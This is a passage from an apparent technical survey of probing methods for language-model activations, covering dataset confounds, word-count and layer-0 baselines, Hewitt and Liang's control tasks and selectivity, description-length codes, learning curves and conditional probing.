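But "deductive" and "from LogiQA" are the same label in this dataset, so the probe could have used the topic, vocabulary or layout. Even the number of answer options helps, since αNLI problems have two and the others have four. A probe given only this number could reach 67% accuracy by identifying every abductive problem and guessing between the other two kinds, which would be right half the time. (The paper reports only 33.3% for such a probe, which suggests that the classifier did not fit properly.) When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the problems with four options, accuracy was still nearly perfect, so the sources differ in other ways too.

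They then residualised the activations by using a linear regression to predict each activation from the suspected confounds (the source, the number of options and the length of the response) and subtracting the prediction. When they trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing.

The test by Sahoo and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that the separation came entirely from the format. Each kind of reasoning comes from its own source, so removing what the source predicts amounts to subtracting each class's own average. All three classes then have practically the same average, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to find, even if the model has a direction for deductive reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, which removes only the option count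 and length, to future work. Their experiment does show that 100% accuracy on such a dataset is not evidence that the model represents reasoning. Better evidence would require one benchmark with different kinds of reasoning in the same format.

This curve also started near chance and rose with depth. The probe read the last token of the prompt, and all the prompts ended with the same instructions, so layer 0 contains nothing about the problem at that position. Attention brings in both the content and the format in later layers, so a curve that starts low can still reflect a confound.

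*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports perfect probe scores at every tested layer for a difference unrelated to the concept being studied. Qwen2.5-7B split short biographies into single claims, and Yen studied cases where the model replaced a date in the text with the one it had learned in training. The biographies came in two versions, one with an altered year and one with vague wording, and each version had its own instruction. Probes for the replaced dates had an AUROC of at least 0.96 at all 21 layers tested, but probes that only had to tell which version an ordinary claim came from reached 1.00 at every one of these layers. Yen also discarded a comparison between two types of error because 157 of the 158 examples of one type came from the vague biographies.

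The model's own output can also contain a confound. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) used probes to predict a model's loss at each token, a measure of how badly it predicts the next one. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the probe's score correlated with the loss at 0.514. But loss is usually higher when a model is unsure, and its confidence can be read from the output as the probability of its most likely next token. Controlling for this confidence and for the length of the activation vector reduced the correlation to 0.289. Controlling for the spread of the output probabilities as well reduced it to 0.211.

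The confound and the target overlap only partly here, so removing the confound does not automatically remove the target. The remaining correlation is therefore informative, and with shuffled labels it was only 0.014. Across 14 models, the control removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation (44% to 76% in individual models), so on average more than half of what these probes appeared to find was available without looking inside the network.

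### Baselines for words and datasets

The easiest check is the layer-0 baseline, the accuracy of the same probe on the input embeddings. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) combined it with several other checks in *From Encoding to Generation*. They probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions, using 400 short descriptions of situations for each, and averaged the activations over all tokens.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy |
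|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word counts, no language model | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 0 | 54.5% |
| Probe at layer 11 (best layer) | 63.6% |

The word-count classifier uses TF-IDF, a bag-of-words method that gives more weight to rare words. It matches the layer-0 probe almost exactly, as expected, because that probe also scores words one at a time. The best probe beats guessing by 54 percentage points, but only 9 of these come from the network's layers. The shuffled-label control does not reveal this. The layers helped with some pairs of emotions but not others. The best-layer probe was no better than word counts at telling "afraid" from "terrified" (60.3% against 61.4%), but clearly better at telling "furious" from "grateful" (98.0% against 87.5%).

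A layer-0 baseline depends on which activations the probe reads. Abdelwahab and colleagues probed Llama-3-8B for ambition. At the last token of each text, layer-0 accuracy was close to 50%, because that token's embedding contains little information about the rest of the text. When they averaged the embeddings of all tokens, accuracy was 87%, close to the 91% they found at layer 15. With last-token probes, accuracy starts near chance and then rises, but much of this rise may come from attention gathering information about earlier words at the last position, rather than from the network working out the concept. An attention head that weights all tokens equally would do this in a single layer. Anyone who probes the last token should therefore also report a baseline that has access to all the words.

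Word counts provide such a baseline without using the model, and that baseline can be high. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF (weighted word counts) alone on datasets of toxic text and of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. TF-IDF did less well on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" cause errors. Word counts would probably also have exposed the problem in Sahoo and colleagues' dataset, because logic puzzles and science questions use different vocabulary.

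Test examples whose wording points to the wrong answer make this comparison stricter. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests to test probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes were right about the misleading aspect in 79% of cases, while classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings from another model were right in about 62%. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than surface wording, although the dataset could contain other cues that neither type of classifier captures.

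Another model can serve as a baseline for what can be inferred from the prompt alone. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a small model this way. There were only 100 prompts, and the large model asked a clarifying question instead of answering 42 of them, while the small model never gave these divergent responses. Probes on the large model already had a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at layer 0. Probes on the small model reached 0.72, against 0.87 for the large one, so the baseline accounts for more than half of the apparent gain over chance. The rest could reflect the large model's decision about how to respond or, as the paper acknowledges, a more detailed representation of the same prompts. An outside model of similar size would make the comparison more convincing.

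How the researcher splits the data matters just as much. Yen also trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset in which each question appears twice, once with a passage that supports the known answer and once with a passage that contradicts it. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test example the other version's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. When Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split, it was 0.56. The leak was easy to notice here because it lowered accuracy. If near-duplicates share a label, the same mistake raises accuracy and is easy to mistake for a good result.

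Keeping whole templates out of the training set is a stronger test, and Wilam's probes for Python constructs passed it. Reblitz-Richardson applied it to moral judgments that depend on more than one word. The 200 sentence pairs keep the action the same but change its motive, target, consequence or role. For example, someone lies to their parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on three of these four types of change and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the decisive words with the other three. The probes' accuracy was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a baseline using word counts.

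This shows that the probes did not just memorise particular words. It is weaker evidence that they detect a moral judgment that depends on several words together, because "humiliate" and "guilty" sound negative on their own. Embeddings place words with similar meanings close together, whereas word counts treat all words as unrelated, so a probe on averaged layer-0 embeddings would be a fairer baseline for these sentences.

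Some probes fail this kind of test despite passing the usual checks. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a piece of reasoning was valid. Accuracy was high on held-out examples from the training groups and dropped to chance with random labels, which the paper takes as a sign that the probes had not learned spurious correlations. But the same probes scored at chance or below on a separate group of cases, in which faulty reasoning had fooled the model. The probes had probably learned to detect some other property that correlated with validity in the training groups but not in the fooled cases.

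## How much of the accuracy belongs to the probe?

A probe that can identify which word an activation comes from can also memorise a label for each word. It will then do well on held-out sentences that contain the same words, even if the network does not represent the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation by giving each word a meaningless label and training a probe to predict it. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real task, and called the difference selectivity. Selectivity helps in choosing a probe, but it can't show where a concept is represented when accuracy is the same at every layer, because it then varies only with how easily the probe can identify the word.

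### How to build a control task

The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe has to choose one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, for each word in a sentence. A control task for it takes four steps:

1. List the word types in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word such as "love", however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each type. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often than rare ones, so that both tasks have similar label frequencies.
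3. Relabel the corpus. Every occurrence of a word gets the tag drawn for its type, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, score it on held-out sentences, and subtract this score from the accuracy on the real task.

Suppose there are three training sentences and two labels, N for noun and V for verb. A coin toss for each word type assigns V to "dogs", "run" and "walks", and N to "love" and "hurts".

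| Training sentence | Real labels | Control labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs run | N V | V V | V N |
| Love hurts | N V | N N | V N |
| Dogs love walks | N V N | V N V | N N V |

The test sentence is "Cats love walks". On the real task, the probe needs the context to tag "love", which was a noun once and a verb once in training. On the control task, it can label "love" and "walks" from the words alone, using the labels they had in training. "Cats" is new, so the probe can only guess its label, with a 50% chance of being right. The best expected accuracy on the control task is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 83%. In general, the ceiling is the share of held-out words that also occur in training, plus the share guessed correctly from the rest.

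Shuffling the labels can make "dogs" V in one sentence and N in another, so neither label helps the probe with a new sentence. A shuffled-label control therefore can't measure how much a probe memorises. If each word type instead keeps one random label throughout, the probe can apply what it learned to the test sentences, but only by recognising the word.

Later work often blurs this distinction. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which could mean either procedure. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random answer and treats above-chance accuracy as a sign of probe capacity. If each question occurs only once, memorizing the training answers doesn't help the probe on held-out questions, and the test amounts to shuffling the labels.

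Subtracting shuffled-label accuracy from real accuracy gives almost no information beyond real accuracy itself, because shuffled-label accuracy is always close to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this difference, called selectivity, at every layer after swapping whole sequences of labels between examples. On one task, parity, real accuracy was at least 0.9997 and shuffled-label accuracy stayed within 0.002 of 0.5 at every layer, so the selectivity curve is the flat accuracy curve moved down by about 0.5.

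### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers, which read the sentence word by word in both directions. On the first recurrent layer, they found these percentages for part of speech:

| Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
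| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. It therefore uses nearly all of its extra power to memorise, and memorising may also account for its tiny gain on the real task. Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe can fit only a limited number of random labels per dimension, so it can memorise less. The rank-10 probe compresses each activation to ten numbers before it scores the 45 tags, which lowers accuracy by 7.2 points on the control task but only 0.2 on the real one.

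Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not reliably raise it. With dropout, the selectivity of the probe with one large hidden layer fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

The choice of probe was harder in a second task, finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three parents: the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words without a hidden layer, reached 89.0% accuracy on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the more complex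 probe here, since the simpler one may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

### Two rankings of the same layers

ELMo's layers rank differently by linear probe accuracy than by selectivity. As a baseline, Hewitt and Liang used an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The network mixes context into each word's embedding, but in a way that was not learned.

| Activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
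|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer has the highest accuracy, but the second has the highest selectivity, far above that of the untrained network, which it barely beats on accuracy. Hewitt and Liang explain this through word identity, which is strong evidence about part of speech. The first layer is closer to the embeddings, so a probe can identify the word more easily there and use it to predict the tag. The word is harder to identify at the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% must rely more on something the network has computed. If they are right, the first layer's 0.6-point lead in accuracy need not mean that it represents part of speech better.

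They report that all their probes are more selective on the second layer, but their figures include an exception. For grammatical parents, the bilinear probe was both more selective (6.7 against 6.2) and more accurate (89.7% against 84.5%) on the first layer than on the second.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tested the question more directly in *Conditional probing*. They gave the probe the word's embedding alongside the activation, so that no layer could gain an advantage by making the word easier to identify. They then measured how many more bits of uncertainty about the label a linear probe could remove with both than with the embedding alone. For detailed English part-of-speech tags, the gain was 0.21 bits at the first layer and 0.20 at the second. When they instead probed each layer without the embedding and subtracted the embedding's score, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16.

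So differences in access to the word explain most of the first layer's lead, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But the first layer does not fall behind the second once these are accounted for, so the second layer's 5.4-point advantage in selectivity is no reason to think that it represents part of speech better. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, conditioning on the embedding also changed the shape of the curve. The apparent decay of part-of-speech information in later layers was limited to information already available in the embedding.

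### The dispute over complex probes

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activation R. A probe's average loss on held-out examples gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the label and H_q(T | R) is the probe's loss, both in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so on this definition a researcher should always use the best probe available. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe succeeds because the representation encodes linguistic structure or because the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, because a probe can learn the task only if the activations contain the information.

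Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong goal. An encrypted document, like Alain and Bengio's hex dump, contains all the information, but a reader without the key can't use it. They treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about the form in which the information is available, so a more powerful probe would test a different hypothesis. Description length, a rival measure, instead penalizes complex probes.

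The reply is convincing for comparisons between layers. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained network, 97.3% on the first layer and 97.0% on the second, so the added power almost erased the differences. A perfect probe with access to the whole sentence would erase them entirely, since every layer contains the same information. Using the best probe therefore makes sense for estimating whether information is present, but it doesn't help find the layer where that information becomes easy to read.

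Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since people learn words by memorising them. They add that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them. This objection shows why selectivity is not a share of the accuracy. The linear probe's 71.2% on the control task does not mean that it memorised 71.2 of its 97.2 points on the real one, and word identity is legitimate evidence about part of speech. Comparing layers is still a problem, however. If accuracy combines what the probe infers from the word with what the network has computed from the context, it can stay flat across layers while one contribution grows and the other shrinks.

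The two sides also disagree about what the probes' errors show. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the more complex probe often mistook singular proper nouns, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspect that it combined a plural ending and a proper-noun feature in a way the network does not. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the complex probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simple one must mislead more often. The probes' accuracies are 97.3% and 97.2%, and a difference this small gives little support to either argument. The dispute also doesn't affect comparisons of layers that use the same probe throughout.

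Some of the dispute arises from how probes are scored. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion, information gain over a baseline, have very similar estimation errors if both are calculated from the probe's loss. They should then favour similar probes. However, Hewitt and Liang calculated selectivity from accuracy, and the rank correlation between that version and information gain was only 0.09 to 0.16 in English, French and Spanish.

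### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against Hewitt and Liang's claim that, because a control task's labels are random, only the probe itself can learn it. They trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the text, so that a frozen GPT-2 would output the label as its next token. They compared this prompting probe with ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

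| Probe | Trained, real task | Trained, control | Random, real task | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Network with hidden units | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, the prompting probe is barely more accurate than always choosing the most common tag, which gets 12.58%. By this test, it is the best of the three probes because it learns the least by itself. But it also has the highest control accuracy on the trained network, which makes it the least selective. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by comparing control accuracy on the two networks. All three probes do worse on the control task when the weights are random, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

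Of all the objections, this one matters most for comparing layers. If the same probe scores differently on the control task at two layers, the cause must lie in the activations. Write A_k for real accuracy at layer k, C_k for control accuracy and S_k for selectivity. Then, for any two layers j and k,

S_k − S_j = (A_k − A_j) − (C_k − C_j).

From ELMo's first layer to its second, part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.6 points and control accuracy by 6.0, so selectivity rises by 5.4. The rise comes entirely from the control task, which contains no information about part of speech. If probe accuracy is the same at every layer, selectivity rises by exactly as much as control accuracy falls, so the selectivity curve shows where words become harder to identify, whatever concept is being probed.

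Newer models also have this kind of plateau. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for inflection (grammatical forms such as the past tense or the plural). Linear accuracy was generally between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. For the lemma, a word's dictionary form, it began at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Words therefore become harder to identify linearly in deeper layers, which would raise selectivity for inflection even if nothing about inflection changed.

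Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the probes did far better with real labels than with random ones. For lemmas it was near zero, and Li and Subramani conclude that models retrieve lemmas by memorisation. But a word nearly always has the same lemma, so predicting lemmas means learning one label per word, as in the control task. The near-zero selectivity therefore follows from the experiment's design and is weak evidence about the models.

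The same problem affects rising selectivity curves. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven models for part of speech in six languages. They found that selectivity was low in the early layers and peaked in the deeper ones, and concluded that syntactic information concentrates in the middle to last layers. That may be true, but falling control accuracy would produce the same pattern. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) also found that selectivity rises with depth, and attributes the rise to words being easier to memorise from lower layers. Studies that report selectivity by layer should therefore also plot real and control accuracy separately.

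### Controls for whole sentences

Many of today's probes are trained to detect properties of a whole sentence or a piece of reasoning, such as harmful intent or an error. Control tasks can be used for these labels too, because they only need a property that recurs in both the training and the test data and that a probe could use as a shortcut, such as a template, a topic, a key word or a position in the text. Aduah and Meyer consider control tasks inapplicable to sentence-level labels because the random labels belong to words, but the method doesn't require that. For labels that depend on several adjacent tokens, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) assigns one random value to each pair or triple of tokens.

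For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained a linear probe on activations from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They copied the activation at each token into a second run, in which the same model had to answer at once, and labeled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. The probe had to predict this label from the activation, on questions it had not seen in training.

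The questions don't recur, but the positions do, since every chain has a tenth and a fiftieth token. Earlier positions also recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by working out how far along the chain an activation lies. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this:

- The origin control gives all activations at one position the same random label, while preserving the overall success rate. A probe can learn it only by recovering the position. This is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control task, with positions in place of words.
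- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, separately in each part of the data. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which question succeeds becomes random. The score shows how far a probe could get by predicting that rate.

Averaged over 25 tasks, the AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B was:

| Layer | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
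|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.819 | 0.625 | 0.551 |
| 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| 31 | 0.838 | 0.620 | 0.552 |

Position alone thus adds little accuracy on average, though it matters more in some tasks. In multistep arithmetic, the probe at layer 29 reached 0.879 and the within-position control reached about 0.70, so position could account for roughly half of the gain over chance. The control scores barely change across these three layers, so selectivity closely follows the real scores and adds nothing to the comparison between layers.

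To apply this to a concept such as betrayal, a researcher could take several hundred verbs, use each in many sentences, and split each verb's sentences between the training and test sets. The control task gives each verb a random label. If the probe scores 99% on real labels and 98% on random ones, recognising the verbs would be enough to explain the result.

With only 20 verbs and thousands of coordinates, a linear probe can probably fit any labelling of the verbs, so selectivity will be near zero even if the model represents betrayal. The eight digits in Bernardi and colleagues' network posed the same problem. With so few verbs or digits, testing the probe on ones left out of training is more informative.

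Shuffling the real labels within each verb, as in the within-position control, works only if the same verb appears with both labels. If each verb has only one label, for example if every sentence with "betrayed" is positive, shuffling changes nothing, so the control matches the real task and selectivity is zero. This correctly shows that the dataset cannot separate the concept from the verb. Shuffling within sources would have revealed the same problem in Sahoo and colleagues' dataset, where each kind of reasoning came from its own source.

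Experiments can also remove the recurring property. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes models for the number of characters in a word and argues that control tasks don't suit this setting. It uses training and test sets with no word types in common. The ceiling on the control task then falls to chance under Hewitt and Liang's formula, so memorised labels cannot help. A probe can still benefit from similarities between words, which no control with random labels measures.

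### What high selectivity leaves open

The untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment had a selectivity of 20.6, although it had learned nothing from context. Its word embeddings came from the trained ELMo, so a probe could learn one tag for a whole group of similar words, which works for real tags but not for random ones. High selectivity rules out memorising arbitrary labels word by word, but the embeddings may already make the concept easy to read, so the layer-0 baseline is still necessary.

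A control task also tests only for the shortcut it was designed for. Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls deal with position, but some questions may be easier than others and have more recovering activations throughout the chain. A probe that detects easy questions would beat both controls without distinguishing recovering activations from failed ones within any one chain. Shuffling the labels within each question would measure how much this shortcut contributes to the probe's accuracy.

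Other shortcuts are patterns in the text that also hold for new examples. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared published probes with classifiers that used no language model and saw only short sequences of characters or words from the input. For true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, these classifiers reached 0.97 to 0.99. For a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, they reached 0.92 to 0.98, against 0.94 to 0.98 for the probes that read a model's activations. The conversations used for the user attributes were written to reveal them, so the comparison can't show whether the model represents them.

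Garg's results for truth were more favourable to the probes when the test statements differed from the training ones. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier scored 0.49, which is chance level, while the published probes reached 0.97. This is much better evidence than a high score within one dataset, because the answer can no longer be read from the wording.

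Selectivity also doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. Wang and colleagues tracked selectivity in Pythia models during training and used gradients to measure how strongly the model's loss responds to changes along the probe's directions. For part of speech at the third layer of Pythia-1B, this sensitivity peaked and then fell, although probe performance typically rose to a plateau. The gradients are only indirect evidence of use, but they show that the relation between the probe's directions and the model's predictions can change while selectivity stays stable.

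Low selectivity is equally weak evidence that an intervention will fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six models on naming an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. Scores were at least 0.82, but the control probes did as well or better, probably because there are only about eight colours. The paper therefore rejected all six results. Yet adding a vector for the colour-naming task to the activations made most of the models perform it, with accuracies of 0.48 to 0.90.

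## Which measurements still tell layers apart?

A probe can score 99% at two layers that still differ. It may have needed a hundred examples at one layer and ten thousand at the other, or it may keep working on new data at only one of them. Several measurements can detect such differences after accuracy has levelled off, but each has limits, and they sometimes give different results for which layer is best.

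### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a number of bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and labels of a dataset, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. With K possible labels and no probe, each label costs log₂ K bits. If both have a probe that gives label y_i the probability p(y_i | x_i), where x_i is the activation, all the labels together cost only

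−Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i) bits.

Researchers normally train a probe by minimising cross-entropy loss. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a fifty-fifty guess.

Bob does not have the probe at the start, so the description length must also include the cost of conveying it. In the variational code, Alice sends the weights, but only as precisely as the predictions require. The probe has a probability distribution β over its weights θ, and Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a default distribution α. The total cost is

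KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far β has moved from α, and it serves as a measure of the probe's complexity. Weights that can vary without spoiling the predictions add little to it. A probe that memorises many separate cases needs many precise weights, so its KL divergence is high.

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on a training procedure, including its random seed, and divide the n labels into blocks that end at positions t_1 < t_2 < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first block without compression. Both train the same probe on it, Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue in this way to the end. The total is

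L_online = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_{i=2}^{S} Σ_{j in block i} log₂ p(y_j | x_j; θ_{i−1}),

where θ_{i−1} stands for the weights learned from all the blocks before block i.

Suppose we split 1,024 yes-or-no labels into blocks that end at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The probe predicts well after the first block at layer A but improves slowly at layer B.

| Labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits |
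|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 65–128 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 57.6 |
| 129–256 | 0.1 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 89.6 |
| 257–512 | 0.1 | 25.6 | 0.4 | 102.4 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 51.2 |
| Total | | 160 | | 364.8 |

Both probes end at 0.1 bits per label, so a test at the end of training would not distinguish the layers. The code for layer B is more than twice as long because its probe needed several hundred examples to become equally good.

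The online code has a minimum length, because the first block takes t_1 log₂ K bits at any layer. If 64 examples were enough for a perfect probe at every layer, every layer would have a codelength of 64 bits and the curve would be flat again. A smaller first block lowers this minimum. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of their data.

A probe's online codelength depends only on the learning algorithm and the data, with no separate penalty for model complexity (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). Researchers who compare layers should therefore use the same training procedure for each layer. They should also rescale the activations, because residual stream vectors get longer with depth, and that alone may make a probe learn faster.

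A short code doesn't rule out confounds either. If each class has its own dataset, and a probe needs only a few examples to learn which dataset a text comes from, the code for the labels will be short whether or not the network represents the concept.

### What "best layer" means in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a design with low selectivity. The codelengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

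| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Selectivity | Codelength, real | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags have a far longer codelength, measured in bits. Between layers 0 and 1, accuracy on the real tags rises by less than four points, while the codelength falls by almost half.

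Accuracy barely distinguishes layers 1 and 2, and their order depends on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%, but with another the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' codelengths stayed well apart over five seeds.

On the real task, the code is shortest at layer 1, but selectivity is highest at layer 2. The rankings differ because selectivity also depends on the control task, and words are harder to identify at layer 2. The difference in units, bits for one measure and accuracy for the other, does not explain the disagreement. The control codelength minus the real codelength is 385 at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2, so layer 2 also leads in bits.

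This probe therefore learns the tags most easily from layer 1, while real tags have the largest advantage over memorised ones at layer 2. When Hewitt and colleagues also gave the probe the word's embedding, the difference between the two layers almost disappeared. The best layer for part of speech depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and none of these rankings shows where ELMo computes the tag.

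The two codes can also rank layers differently. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks in a second experiment, but this holds only for the variational code. The online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 for named entities (26 against 27 thousand bits) and for semantic relations (8.6 against 8.8). Differences this small are too weak a basis for ranking layers.

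As a check, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings but randomized the weights above them. For part of speech, codelength was 273 thousand bits at both random layers, compared with 209 thousand and 252 thousand at the trained layers. So codelength did not produce a difference between two layers that had learned nothing.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used online codelength to compare every layer of several BERT-type models on 396,347 short biographies labeled with the person's gender. The labels became harder to compress through most of the network and were easiest to compress at the last layer. Near the end, they compressed better with a random-weight network than with the trained one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the models first abstract away from gender and later reintroduce it. Codelength does not show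 what the models do with gender, so the curve supports a narrower conclusion, that gender is harder to learn from those middle and late layers.

### Learning curves

The online codelength summarises a learning curve, which plots a probe's performance against the number of training examples. The full curve shows at which training set sizes the layers differ. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) plots these curves for LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in ELMo. Its probes predict part of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels for a word's grammatical role.

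With all the training data, probes on an untrained LSTM scored only 3 points lower than probes on the best trained model for part of speech and 8 points lower for supertags. With 1% of the data, probes on the untrained LSTM scored below those on every trained model, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The same cut in data lowered the best trained model's scores by only 2 points for part of speech and 9 for supertags.

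Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of data, the probe memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a given word's activation. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained network, which fits their explanation.

More recent work describes learning curves with a formula. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. They define probe error E as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a probe that reads every layer and token, they found that the error after D labels is roughly

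E(D) = E_∞ + (0.5 − E_∞) · D₀ / (D + D₀).

E_∞ is the error that remains with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe's error is halfway between guessing and E_∞. In the Qwen2.5 family, D₀ fell from 8,200 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. The error curve for a linear probe on a single layer needed one more constant because it fell more gradually.

Wu and Wei compared models, but the same two numbers could also describe layers. Suppose two layers both have a floor of 0.01, but D₀ is 50 at one and 500 at the other. After 100,000 labels, their AUROCs are 0.990 and 0.988, which would look the same on a probe curve. After 100 labels, they are 0.83 and 0.58.

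Learning curves also saturate when the task is easy enough. On several publicly available safety datasets, Wu and Wei's probes were close to the maximum with 32 labeled examples, often because the words alone were enough to predict the label. Wu and Wei therefore built new datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

They also plot the error on a logarithmic scale, so that a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 takes up as much space as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01. This makes differences between near-perfect accuracies visible if the test set is large enough to measure them, and theirs had 36,000 examples per task.

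### Usable information beyond the words

Codelength rewards a layer for making a label easy to learn. Conditional probing asks how much a layer adds to something the researcher already has, usually the word embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues base it on a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that the best probe in V leaves about a label Y, given activation R, is

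H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y),

where f[R](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R). If V contained every possible function, this would be ordinary mutual information. With linear probes, it can grow from one layer to the next.

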